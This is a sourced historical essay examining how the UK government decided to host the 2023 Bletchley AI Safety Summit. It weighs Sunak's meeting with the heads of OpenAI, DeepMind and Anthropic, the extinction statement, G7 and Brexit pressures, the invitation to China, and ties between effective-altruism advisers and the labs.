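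Sunak's order of events fits this evidence better than TIME's, but his claim that it all happened overnight may be too simple. Some of his MPs were already calling for a summit, so he did not have to come up with the idea on the evening of 24 May. In the same interview he recalled facing nervous officials in "early '23" with a plan for a global summit in six months. He was probably being imprecise about the date, since six months before the summit was the beginning of May, but it could also mean that he had been considering a summit before he met the chief executives. If he suggested the idea to them on 24 May and told his staff the next day to make it happen, both accounts are roughly right.

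The chief executives did not ask for a summit in either account. TIME reported that Sunak invited them to one. Sunak remembered them asking politicians to take the risks seriously, and he then chose a summit as the way to do it. Their agreement on this point is some evidence that it is true, because the two accounts differ on so much else. It would be stronger evidence if one of them clearly came from the companies.

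### The declaration that nobody had published

The declaration in TIME's account can only be the extinction statement, which was published on 30 May, so Sunak could not have read it in a newspaper on 24 May.

He could have seen it privately. The three men may have signed by the time they came to London, and someone in a lab, at the Center or among the other signatories might have shown it to an official. In that case, Downing Street would have known almost a week in advance that the heads of the three labs were about to publicly warn about extinction, and Sunak would have had a strong reason to ask about it and prepare a response.

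TIME's sources may instead have confused two events. By January 2025, anyone who remembered that Sunak had asked about existential threats in late May would also have remembered the headlines about extinction a few days later, and could easily have associated the statement behind those headlines with the meeting. The sources or Perrigo may also have used the statement as shorthand for earlier warnings, such as Altman's.

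Merged memories seem the likelier explanation, because they do not require a leak that nobody has reported. Sunak would also have had a good story to tell Smith if he had seen the warning before the public did, and the fact that he did not tell it slightly supports this explanation. The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signature and may still have the dates, which could probably settle the question.

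If the sources were wrong about the timing of the declaration, they may also have been wrong about the timing of the invitation and the agreement on access. Those too became public in the weeks after the meeting, and anyone looking back could have mistakenly dated them to 24 May.

### Did the labs agree to open their models?

Sunak announced in a June speech, about three weeks after the meeting, that the labs had promised "early or priority access" to their models. TIME described this as the deal he had struck on 24 May. But Perrigo also reported that British officials had negotiated the wording with the companies and were still trying to work out what it meant when Sunak gave the speech.

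The joint statement contains only the promise to work closely with the Taskforce. If the three men had agreed to something as unusual as government testing of unreleased products, Sunak would have had good reason to announce it that evening. He may have held it back because the companies' lawyers had not seen it, or because he wanted to save it for the speech. In 2026 he described model sharing as one of the agreements reached at Bletchley and did not connect it with the May meeting.

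The chief executives probably agreed to access in principle on 24 May, or at least did not object, and officials worked out the wording over the next three weeks. Access may instead have first come up after the meeting. Either way, the government seems to have asked for access, which the companies had not publicly offered.

### What the government has not released

The government does not appear to have published any minutes of the meeting, or the agenda and briefing papers that officials would normally prepare. The log does not list the officials who accompanied Sunak or the advisers who accompanied the lab leaders. There is also no public record of who first proposed the meeting. The letters or emails that arranged it would show whether the companies requested it or de Zoete invited them, and the minutes might show whether anyone mentioned a summit.

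Several people could supply the missing details, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, none of whom gave any of the accounts above under his own name. Another is De Zoete, who was Sunak's adviser on AI in 2023 and 2024 and led the work on the summit, according to his official biography, the UK Government's *Henry De Zoete*. He is now the director of the AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025.

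## How did the government get from that meeting to a summit?

By his own account, Sunak told his staff on 25 May that he wanted world leaders and AI companies in one room. He announced the summit 13 days later. In between, the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, and Downing Street prepared for his first official visit to Washington as prime minister.

### The fortnight before the announcement

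Sunak responded to the extinction statement within a day or so. He accepted that reports of an existential risk would worry people, and said the government was "looking very carefully at this". He pointed to his meeting with the chief executives the week before as a sign that he was already working on guardrails. He also said that Britain could "play a leadership role" internationally.

The Guardian's *UK should play leading role on global AI guidelines* (2023), published on 31 May, reported these remarks and described Sunak as rapidly shifting his position. Ministers were moving away from the March white paper as experts warned of an existential threat. Officials told the newspaper that Sunak would ask in Washington for Britain to have a leading role in coordinating global guidelines. They thought a new international organisation was unrealistic, but they wanted to help coordinate what European,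 Asian and American governments were doing.

The article does not mention a summit. Officials may have been saving the news for the trip, or Sunak may have decided to lead some international effort but not what form it would take. The first public evidence of a firm plan dates from June.

On 5 June Matt Clifford, who was advising Sunak on the Taskforce, made headlines. The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) reported him as saying that in two years AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans", and that producers needed global regulation. According to the IET, the British engineering institution, Clifford complained that headlines like this did not reflect his views. But he had called even the short-term risks "pretty scary", citing biological weapons and large cyberattacks, which became the summit's main concerns.

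By the time Sunak was in Washington, outsiders knew roughly what he wanted. The Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* described an autumn summit in London as the first part of a three-part plan, which also included a global watchdog. The government had not yet named a venue.

### The announcement of 7 June

The government gave its reasons in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, a press release of 7 June. It first cited the extinction statement, in which "dozens of leading experts" had warned the week before that AI could endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons do. It did not mention that the heads of the three labs were among those experts. It then cited Sunak's talks with other leaders, including the whole G7, the group of large rich democracies. After that it mentioned the Downing Street meeting, in the same sentence as a roundtable that Chloe Smith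 had held with the AI industry.

At the time, the government presented the meeting as one of several conversations and did not say that the idea for a summit came out of it. But in 2026 Sunak remembered it as the "particular moment that led to the summit".

If Sunak decided on 25 May, the statement published on 30 May cannot have been his reason, as the official version has it, unless Downing Street had seen the text early. Officials could still have had a good motive for putting the statement first, because a warning from eminent scientists is a better public justification for a summit than a private talk with three businessmen. If Sunak decided only in June, the statement may have mattered a great deal, and he has misremembered the decision as belonging to an earlier, more dramatic evening. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) is closer to the second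 version, describing policymakers in June as "in a state of panic" after the statement. But that report dates from the eve of the summit, and its opening does not show that panic led to any decision in Downing Street.

The release also promoted Britain as a place for AI companies. Officials said that the AI sector employed 50,000 people, that leaving the European Union let the country act faster, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had opened London offices the month before. They also announced that Palantir, an American data company, would make Britain its European headquarters for AI development. A reader could fairly conclude that the government wanted investment as well as safety, but it is hard to tell from a press release which it wanted more, because departments add whatever good news they have.

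All five of the outside endorsements came from company executives:

| Who | Company | What he endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | International cooperation, and the summit's "critical role" in it |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Sunak's decision to bring "the world together to find answers" |
| Hugh Milward | Microsoft UK | The "multi-lateral agreement" Sunak was proposing |
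| Marc Warner | Faculty | Britain's ability to lead and to foster collaboration |
| Alexander Karp | Palantir | London as a place to hire engineers and build AI |

Karp did not mention safety or the summit. Faculty, a British AI firm, had just become OpenAI's technical partner in the UK. Both Faculty and Palantir had sent people to Smith's roundtable, according to the attendance list the UK government (2023) published on 2 June. The release quoted no academics, campaigners or foreign officials, although it based its case on a warning from experts.

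There is also no endorsement from OpenAI. Altman may have had doubts about the plan, or his office may not have answered in time. The endorsements show that Hassabis and Amodei knew of the summit before the public did and were happy to be seen supporting it, but not that either man had asked for it, since a press office usually collects such quotations after ministers have decided.

### Biden's support

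A summit on frontier AI would have achieved little without the United States, because most of the companies were American. Sunak got President Biden's backing on 8 June at a joint press conference in the White House, transcribed in *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (Biden, 2023). "We're looking to Great Britain to lead that effort this fall," Biden said, referring to the effort to assemble a group of nations to deal with AI. He gave the developers' own warnings as a reason for his support, saying that he had met the "very architects" of the technology and that they were worried about it getting out of hand.

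Sunak again cited the extinction statement, calling it a warning from "the pioneers of artificial intelligence". When a reporter asked about the statement, he said that the technology was moving faster than people had expected and that the statement "kind of reminded us" to work urgently. The word "reminded" is consistent with his having already decided to act. He later recalled the speed of progress as one of two messages he had heard from the lab leaders, and his June 2023 remarks give that part of his recollection some support.

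The endorsement was valuable to Sunak at home. The BBC (2023) headed its analysis "Biden said what Sunak wanted to hear", and its correspondent noted that Sunak, as a Brexit supporter, particularly needed to show that Britain still had influence in Washington. In 2026 Sunak recalled that Biden had also promised to send the vice-president. The transcript contains no such promise, so Biden presumably made it privately or later.

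### Five months to organise it

Officials were nervous about Sunak's six-month timetable. He told Tools and Weapons that their reaction was, in effect, "That's brave, Prime Minister", a line civil servants use in the television comedy Yes, Prime Minister to warn a minister off. He said they feared Britain could not pull it off, and he did not recall anyone arguing that the risks of AI were imaginary. By his account, the companies and foreign governments gave him less trouble, though he is not a neutral judge of that.

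Two months later, on 10 August, the government appointed Clifford and Jonathan Black as the summit's public negotiators, Reuters reported in *Britain appoints tech expert and diplomat to spearhead AI summit* (2023). Clifford had co-founded Entrepreneur First, an investment firm that helps people start technology companies. Black had been a deputy national security adviser and Britain's sherpa for the G7 and G20, according to Edgar, a technology reporter. Henry de Zoete led the work from inside Downing Street.

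Clifford has given the fullest first-hand account of the three. In ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, an interview after the summit, he said he worked on the summit for only ten weeks, plus two weeks of handover. Counting back from 1 November, that puts his start in late August, about when the government named Bletchley Park as the venue. Formal talks with other countries and "some frontier AI organisations" began in the first week of September. Sunak said his team visited "every single capital, every single company", which cannot be literally true, but Brad Smith remembered meeting them at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle.

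A TIME profile said Clifford was on first-name terms with the heads of the top AI firms. He told the magazine that governments had protocols for talking to each other but, until 2023, had none for talking to OpenAI or Anthropic. His contacts helped fill that gap.

He found the bargaining harder than he had expected. He told ChinaTalk that he arrived thinking about what Britain wanted on AI and what it could offer in return, then discovered that the big technology companies were also thinking about the Online Safety Bill, which was then going through Parliament and which some of them disliked. Their attitudes to the summit were part of a longer negotiation with the British state.

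Clifford gave Sunak much of the credit for what happened in 2023. The prime minister believed that time to act was limited, and that Britain was small and nimble enough to use it. Clifford also thought DeepMind's London base mattered, because it gave ministers and officials access to Hassabis and his staff. Clifford and Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department, answered questions from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee the week after the summit.

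### How the subject narrowed to frontier AI

In June the government promised a summit on "the risks of AI, including frontier systems", wording broad enough to include biased hiring software and deepfakes. The scope had narrowed by 4 September, when the government published five objectives for the summit. The first four concerned the safety of frontier AI: a shared understanding of its risks, a process for international collaboration, measures that individual organisations should take, and joint research, including tests of what models can do. The fifth was about using AI for good.

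In a scope paper later in September, the UK government focused the summit on frontier AI, defined as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the best of the day, and on two kinds of risk, misuse and loss of control. It also included a few specialised systems with dangerous abilities.

Officials left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other forums, arguing that the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7 and national governments were already working on these and that a two-day event for about 100 people had to be focused. Paul Rennie, an official at the British embassy in Washington, made a similar case on the Washington AI Network Podcast (2023). He worried that a would-be attacker could learn from a frontier model, but not from a web page, why a weapon recipe had failed. He said the summit was not about the machine learning in captions or music recommendations.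 When the host raised military uses, he answered that "you can only do so much at one time".

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI's effects on society, objected that a definition based on extreme risks would in practice exclude every existing system. This repeated the earlier complaint about distraction, but applied it to a government's agenda. The division of labour partly answers the objection, because the other forums did exist. But no prime minister was telephoning presidents on their behalf, so issues that officials sent to them lost that advantage.

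AI developers helped to supply the vocabulary used to set the summit's scope. Bristows, a London law firm, traced much of the summit's focus to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper co-written by researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper defines frontier AI as "highly capable foundation models" that could pose severe risks to public safety. The British definition is similar, and officials acknowledged that they had built on definitions from "civil society and corporate actors". The government cannot have first found the word "frontier" in the July paper, however, because the press release of 7 June already refers to "frontier systems" and "frontier AI labs".

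There is better evidence of influence on the substance. In *No 10 To Warn About Risks Of Using AI In Bioweapon Creation*, Stacey and Milmo reported that officials had grown more worried about bioweapons and systems evading human control after recent discussions with senior technology figures. Clifford also relied on a developer when he publicly made the case for the summit shortly before it opened. In PoliticsHome's *Britain can become a leader in AI safety*, he quoted Amodei's warning to the US Senate that coming systems "could be misused on a grand scale". He trusted Amodei's account of the danger but wanted someone else to measure it, and in the same article he repeated the government's line about companies marking their own homework.

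The security services were pushing in the same direction. UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement of 19 September, lists seven advisers to the Taskforce. Clifford was to be vice-chair, to link the Taskforce's work to the summit. Three of the advisers were national security officials, including the director of GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency, and none of the seven worked for the three labs. People whose job is to prevent attacks would probably have prioritised biological and cyber weapons whatever the companies told them.

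Critics had little chance to change the scope. Donelan met civil society groups in late August, a week before the government published the objectives. The four official events for wider discussion, run with bodies such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, all took place in October, after the scope paper came out.

### The invitation to China

On 19 September the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed that Britain had invited China to Bletchley. The invitation was surprising because Sunak's June announcement had spoken of "likeminded allies" and an "open, democratic international system". In a statement quoted in VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*, Cleverly said "We cannot keep the UK public safe" while excluding one of the leading AI nations.

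The timing was bad for Sunak because news had broken a week earlier that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which the researcher denied. Some Conservative MPs wanted the government to classify China formally as a threat, HuffPost UK reported. Sunak admitted in 2026 that leaving China out would have been "the path of least resistance". He had "wrestled" with the question and discussed it with Biden, Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. He argued that China was the other superpower building the technology, and that Chinese leaders had their own reasons to fear losing control of it.

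Clifford said the government decided "early on" to include China, because a global conversation without it would not have been credible. GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* summarises expert views gathered by the British AI governance research centre. Several participants also favoured including China, suggesting that the summit might be the only chance to do so, since the G7, the OECD and American-led meetings would probably leave it out. None of these accounts mentions any company's involvement in the decision.

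Clifford went to Beijing with other members of the summit team and found he was "pushing on an open door". At the Beijing Academy of AI, researchers presented a list of risks much like the one he knew from Western safety debates, including systems that copy themselves without permission. He thought the moment was unusually favourable because American export controls on chips had left China feeling behind, which gave it more reason to talk about limits. He doubted that even the Bletchley Declaration would have been possible six months later.

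Including China limited what the summit could agree on. Clifford described two layers of agreement, a global one that the British expected from the start to contain little, and a more substantial one among Western countries. That is why China joined the first day of the summit but not the second day's talks on testing. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, called the invitation "a very big call" in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. The former prime minister Liz Truss still objected to the invitation in the week of the summit. According to City AM's *UK minister*, Jonathan Berry replied that Britain would share no innovations with China, and that the talks were about "ensuring the safety of our species".

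By then the negotiators had most of their text. In a report carried by Fortune (2023), Bloomberg described a draft of the declaration it had seen, dated 16 October, which already warned of "significant, even catastrophic, harm". Officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. A week after that date, China and the United States both accepted a version in which "significant" had been changed to "serious".

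## What else was pushing Britain towards a summit?

On 18 May 2023, six days before he met the heads of the three labs, Sunak talked to reporters about AI on his way to a G7 summit in Japan. He wanted countries to introduce the technology "safely and securely with guardrails in place", according to UKTN's *AI needs safety 'guardrails', says Rishi Sunak*. He added that Britain had "a track record of being in a leadership position and bringing people together", and gave the Online Safety Bill as an example.

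Bloomberg Law's *Sunak Strikes Cautious Tone on AI in Call for G-7 Regulation* (2023) reported that Sunak had already discussed AI rules with other leaders at a Council of Europe summit that week. He expected the G7 countries to coordinate their rules. In *PM remarks at the G7 Press Conference*, which the government published on 22 May, Sunak said that AI would need international cooperation, which Britain was "in a natural position to lead".

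Before the three chief executives came to Downing Street, Sunak therefore already wanted guardrails and wanted Britain to bring other countries together. He left this out of his later account, in which their warning set him thinking. His position had been shifting for weeks. In April he had presented the Taskforce as a way to speed up British AI, and earlier in May he told reporters that governments "can't wish this away" and had to balance innovation against risk. UKTN noticed that he sounded more cautious by 18 May.

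The labs could have influenced Sunak before he made the remarks. He had met OpenAI in February and DeepMind in April, and Altman had asked the US Senate for regulation two days before the flight. Sunak himself mentioned the companies, saying they had "looked to us to provide those guard rails".

He was also not yet proposing a new forum like the Bletchley summit. He defended the white paper's "deliberately iterative approach" and talked about coordination within the G7. His remarks at the end of the Japanese summit included four sentences on AI, between passages on investment, China, migration and the war in Ukraine.

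### Outside the room after Brexit

Britain left the European Union in 2020. By 2023 the EU was drafting a comprehensive AI law, and most of the leading AI companies were based in the United States. As a medium-sized country outside both, Britain had to find another way to influence the rules.

The EU and the United States also had their own forum, the Trade and Technology Council. It began in 2021, after Britain had left the EU, so Britain never had a seat, although the Wilson Center wrote that it lost its membership through Brexit. The council met in Luleå, Sweden, on 31 May 2023. The White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023) names the US secretaries of state and commerce, the US trade representative and three European commissioners, but nobody from Britain.

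At Luleå, Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, promised a draft code of conduct for AI companies "within weeks". The code would be voluntary, and she hoped that Britain, Canada, Japan and India would join, according to The Star's *EU, US to ready voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023). The EU and US planned to present it to G7 leaders as a joint proposal (Inside Privacy, *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct*), so Britain would have had the option of signing a code that others had drafted.

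A week later, reporters in Washington asked Sunak whether British influence was waning. He denied it and cited his meeting with the three chief executives as evidence that he was already taking a "leadership role", according to Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK* (2023). He told the BBC that no democracy except the United States could match Britain's strength in AI.

If Sunak decided on 25 May, as he remembers, the Luleå meeting came too late to give him the idea. But it was the council's fourth meeting, so his officials would have long known that the Americans and Europeans were discussing technology without them. Brexit explains well why a British prime minister would want to host something on AI, but less well why he chose extreme risk as the subject, because a summit on AI in medicine or on copyright would also have put Britain at the centre.

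Altman took part in the Luleå talks too. He and Vestager also discussed the code on a call, according to *US and EU to draft an AI code of conduct*, an article by techUK, the British technology industry's trade body. They covered misinformation, outside audits, telling people when they are dealing with an AI, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They also wanted to avoid rules that small firms could not afford to follow.

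Within a week, Altman, the head of OpenAI, had taken part in talks with two sets of governments. The Americans and Europeans went on to work on a code of conduct, while Britain called a summit on safety. Altman may have stressed different things in each place, and in London Hassabis and Amodei were with him. Still, the comparison suggests that access to a lab leader did not by itself push a government towards a summit, and that what the government already wanted also mattered.

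### What the G7 left open

The G7's digital ministers issued a declaration on responsible AI, which Whittaker compared with the British white paper in *Responsible AI and global AI governance*. Shortly afterwards, the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May and agreed to start the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of discussions on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). The talks were to begin by the end of the year and involve the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the Global Partnership on AI, which brings governments and experts together.

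*The Path to Trustworthy AI*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, examined the two G7 texts. The leaders were worried about online harassment, children's safety, privacy, and disinformation from abroad. Their ministers added threats to free expression and human rights. Both groups wanted to protect intellectual property. According to CSIS, they were more concerned about AI spreading harmful content than about dangers inherent in the technology, such as its unpredictability. They accepted that each country could pursue trustworthy AI in its own way, and did not try to make their laws alike.

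Other governments' work on AI gave Britain a motive that had little to do with the labs. Japan was leading the G7's work on generative AI, the EU had its AI Act, and the US and EU had their joint code of conduct. None of these efforts focused mainly on catastrophic risk. A government that wanted to lead on AI in the summer of 2023 could either join a process that another country was running or start one on catastrophic risk.

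British officials were well placed to see the gap. Emran Mian, the senior official in the technology department, told MPs that "the same civil servants and Ministers" had worked on the G7 process and set up the summit (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Clifford, giving evidence beside him, said the G7, the United Nations and the OECD were among the other bodies with AI on their agendas. He said that in the summer he and his colleagues would probably have been happy if the summit had only put AI safety on the international agenda.

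Both men were speaking after the event, when it suited them to present the summit as filling a gap. No public document from May or June shows an official recommending safety because no one else had claimed the subject. The Hiroshima process also gave Sunak a reason not to hold a summit, since Britain already took part in it and a new meeting might look like duplication. One MP asked Mian how Britain would avoid duplicating the G7's work.

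### Legacy, investment and an interest in technology

Sunak had become prime minister in October 2022, after Liz Truss resigned, and had to hold an election by January 2025. Labour was well ahead in the polls. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, Gill (2023) suggested that Sunak might have seen AI as "his best chance at a lasting legacy". It might also have been a distraction from problems at home. Gill thought this could explain why Sunak hurried to call an international summit before Britain had settled its own rules.

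But he also thought that Sunak "should also be taken at his word" that AI mattered, because the summit was unlikely to win many votes. The two motives are compatible, since a prime minister with little time left has to choose a few causes and is more likely to choose ones he believes in. After the summit, Gill judged in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* that Sunak could point to real successes, including the attendance of Harris and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen.

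Sunak had the background to take an interest. He had studied for an MBA at Stanford, in Silicon Valley, and spent 14 years in finance, partly investing in technology companies, according to ACOBA's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025). ACOBA, the committee that vetted the jobs ministers took after leaving office, called him "the driving force" behind the summit. The career details came from Sunak, who was trying to show he was qualified for a job at Anthropic and so had a reason to play up his knowledge of technology.

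Sunak may have been slow to see the importance of AI. Clarke (2025), an Observer profile of Clifford, reported that Reid Hoffman, an investor who was then on OpenAI's board, showed Clifford an early version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2022. Clifford asked whether any government had seen it. None had, and Clifford went on to arrange a meeting between Altman and Sunak, who was not yet prime minister. Several of Clarke's sources said that the demonstration impressed Sunak but that he did not grasp what it meant, and that the public reaction to ChatGPT later surprised him.

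If Clarke is right, Sunak's contact with OpenAI began months before the first meeting in the official log. A private demonstration from a lab was evidently not enough to change government policy in 2022, and the white paper, published well after that early contact, left existential risk to a monitoring team. By May 2023 hundreds of millions of people had heard of ChatGPT, and it would have been much harder to ignore.

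Sunak was also thinking about investment. He opened his remarks in Hiroshima by citing almost £18 billion of new investment from Japanese businesses, and when Downing Street announced the AI summit, it boasted of the new London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. If the government's dates are right, both companies had chosen London before the summit was made public. Ministers could still have hoped that the summit would attract other companies or persuade these two to expand. Shortly before it took place, Clifford wrote that Britain's leadership on safety was "already attracting cutting-edge talent and investment" from the top AI companies.

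The government's wish for investment is hard to separate from developers' advocacy as an explanation for the summit. A government that wants companies to hire in London will take their calls and be reluctant to offend them, whether or not they lobby for anything. But ministers who cared only about investment could have held a trade fair instead of a summit about whether AI might kill everyone, which was an odd way to promote an industry.

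### The advisers and researchers outside the labs

In September 2023 Politico published an investigation arguing that people close to the effective altruism movement had helped to push existential risk up Britain's agenda. Members of the movement, which has its roots in Oxford, try to work out how money and careers can do the most good, and many give high priority to preventing human extinction. Politico pointed to sympathetic advisers in government and to Sunak's contacts with the heads of the labs, which had their own links to the movement. Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, told Politico that six months earlier arguments about existential risk had been "very much on the fringes of credible discussion".

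A government spokesperson disputed that effective altruism had shaped AI policy, and said the strategy aimed to secure the technology's benefits as well as manage its risks. The spokesperson also described Clifford as "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement", which does not rule out a looser connection.

Many of the links the investigation described were only weeks old when it appeared, three months after the summit was announced on 7 June. Links formed after the announcement cannot help to explain the decision to hold the summit.

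| Person or body | By 7 June 2023 | After 7 June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Published his essay on "God-like AI" | Became chair of the Taskforce |
| Matt Clifford | Helped to design the Taskforce; warned on television about AI and weapons | Became one of Sunak's two negotiators for the summit |
| Center for AI Safety | Published the extinction statement | Became a partner of the Taskforce |
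| David Krueger, Cambridge | Started work on the extinction statement | Joined the Taskforce as a researcher |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of Krueger's doctoral students | Began advising the technology department on AI policy in April | Was still working with the department in September |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) | Had worked on extreme risks since 2020 | Briefed Downing Street advisers on regulating frontier AI; arranged to lend the department its head of AI policy for one day a week |
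| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Researched AI policy | Worked with CLTR and staff of AI companies on the July paper about frontier AI |

The entries in the right-hand column help to explain what kind of summit Britain held and why it narrowed to frontier AI. The middle column has less in it. Hogarth's essay is the most likely to have influenced the decision, because it was widely read and the government hired him two months later. But he wanted governments to take over the most dangerous research, which Sunak never proposed.

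The plan that Sunak took to Washington may show whom he and his staff had been listening to. Besides the summit, it included a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency and an international research body connected with Cern, according to the Wilson Center. Hogarth had used Cern as his model in April, and OpenAI had proposed an international agency in May. Both comparisons were common in debates about AI, so Sunak's team may have got them elsewhere. The summit was the only one of the three proposals that Britain went on to organise that year, and it does not match what either Hogarth or OpenAI had publicly asked for. In late May, the Daily Mail reported that Sunak's own MPs were calling for a summit.

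Clifford, an adviser sympathetic to the movement's arguments about AI risk, thought they had spread little in government. He told an effective altruism conference in London that most people in policy were "not familiar" with arguments that nearly everyone in the room would know. He encouraged the audience to join government or go on secondment there, and warned that talk of an apocalypse did not usually work on policymakers. Politico dated the speech only to June, so he may have given it just before or just after the announcement.

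An anonymous AI safety researcher told Politico that effective altruists were "scrambling to be part of" the Taskforce and the summit that Sunak had announced. One of them had apparently said that Sunak was not the "optimal" candidate but at least knew about existential risk. They would probably not have been scrambling to join the summit if they had brought it about.

### Had the lobbying changed, or the world?

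Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge who calls himself an effective altruist, told Politico that groups like his had been petitioning the government for years about AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. Ministers were now more receptive, and he thought this was because the world had "gotten worse", not because the petitioners had improved.

Belfield had a reason to play down the movement's influence, which was attracting hostile attention by then, but his argument is still good. The think tanks were making their case in 2021, when the government gave it a few lines in a national strategy, and in March 2023, when the government gave it a few more in a white paper. Steady lobbying cannot by itself explain a sudden change, though it can explain why ministers, once they wanted advice on extreme risks, could find people in Cambridge, Oxford and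 London who had already worked on them.

Explaining the summit to MPs, Clifford said that OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of $60 million, and that he expected companies to release models in 2024 that had taken 10 to 100 times as much investment. More investment had reliably produced more capable models, but nobody, including their makers, could predict what a particular model would be able to do. Sunak therefore saw the summer of 2023 as "the calm before the storm", and wanted countries to meet before the next models came out.

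Clifford was reporting Sunak's reasoning five months later, and some of it depends on the companies. They knew better than anyone what they planned to spend, and the point about systems surprising their creators is close to what Sunak recalled hearing from the three chief executives. But anyone could see how much better GPT-4 was than the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and its release could have alarmed people even if OpenAI had said nothing about risk. The labs were changing British policy through their releases, which don't count as advocacy, as well as through what they told ministers.

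### How independent were they of the labs?

The outside voices had many ties to the companies. Allan Dafoe, who founded GovAI, still chaired its advisory board while leading long-term AI strategy and governance at DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was an early investor in DeepMind and a former director. He had also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and his Survival and Flourishing Fund was CLTR's main funder.

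Open Philanthropy, a large donor close to effective altruism, had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. It later gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million, the largest part of the Center's funding. Anthropic had raised hundreds of millions of dollars from people and organisations in the movement. Hogarth had invested in Anthropic and in Conjecture, a smaller company that works on AI safety.

Clifford's links matter more for the decision, because he was already advising the government that spring. His website lists Hassabis and Hoffman among the backers of his investment firm, Entrepreneur First, without giving the dates of their investments. Hoffman showed Clifford the OpenAI demonstration at the firm's board meeting in 2022. De Zoete, Sunak's other adviser on AI, had worked with Altman. Because Sunak's main advisers on AI knew the developers personally, it is difficult to treat their advice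 as a wholly separate cause.

Andrea Miotti, head of strategy and governance at Conjecture, told Politico that close ties to the companies had made this branch of the movement "very subservient" to them. Luke Kemp, a researcher at the Cambridge centre who is not an effective altruist, objected to organisations like his seconding staff to government. He argued that they could not be "objective and fair" with such deep connections to the bodies they wanted to regulate.

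In response to the criticism, Michael Levine of Open Philanthropy said that people inspired by effective altruism had warned about AI before the current labs existed, and that many of the groups Open Philanthropy funded now supported strong regulation over the industry's objections. Jess Whittlestone, CLTR's head of AI policy, said she shared the worry about companies dominating the debate and had been pressing for more independent experts at the summit. CLTR described itself as independent and non-partisan. GovAI declined to comment, but acknowledged on its website that dual roles like Dafoe's "warrant careful attention to conflicts of interest".

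One way to judge independence is to compare what these people asked for with what the companies wanted. Hogarth's island would have closed down Anthropic's business, and the pause letter would have kept OpenAI from training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Both came out before the summit decision. The July paper, which staff of three companies helped to write, was much closer to the companies' position. It explored licences for the most powerful models, an idea Altman had suggested to the Senate in May. By this measure, the outsiders were most independent in the months when they could have influenced the decision, and worked more closely with the labs once there was a summit to plan.

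Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI because they wanted to give safety higher priority, and Legg was calling AI the greatest risk of the century in 2011. Some of the developers and some of the researchers had read the same arguments and known each other for years before either group met Sunak. Because the two groups overlapped, their agreement that AI was dangerous was weaker confirmation than it would have been from strangers.

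Sunak and Clifford both later took jobs at Anthropic. ACOBA cleared Sunak's appointment as a paid adviser in September 2025 but banned him from lobbying the British government. Sunak said he would give the money to charity. He told the committee that he had never met Anthropic one to one as prime minister and that the company had approached him after he stopped being leader of the opposition. ACOBA found no suggestion that he had made any decision in office with the job in mind.

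Clifford joined Anthropic in September 2026 to run its international affairs. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told MPs in a letter that Clifford had meant to stay on as chair of ARIA, the government's research funding agency, and that officials had agreed safeguards with him in August. Four days after news of the job broke, he decided to resign from ARIA so that his new role would not become a "distraction". *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) noted that the Guardian said pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, whereas he presented the decision as his own. In the spring of 2023 Anthropic was two years old and had one new chatbot, and there is no evidence that either man then expected to work for it.

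## Did the developers get the summit they had asked for?

Neither account of the Downing Street meeting records the chief executives asking for a summit. But they and their companies had asked governments for other things, and Britain wanted something from them. Comparing those requests with what the summit did gives some idea of how much the labs influenced it.

### What the labs wanted

OpenAI made the most specific requests. On 22 May, two days before the meeting, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outperform experts in most fields and do as much work as one of today's largest corporations. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate, either through a joint project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how much the most advanced systems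 improved each year.

They also thought the world would probably "eventually need" something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors the use of nuclear energy. The new agency would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, demand audits, test them against safety standards, and restrict how developers released them.

The proposal asked for strict rules on systems that nobody had built yet and few new rules on the ones OpenAI was already selling. The three men wrote that the risks of current systems were similar to those of other internet technologies, and they opposed licences and audits for models below "a significant capability threshold". Still, a yearly limit on progress would have constrained OpenAI more than almost any other company.

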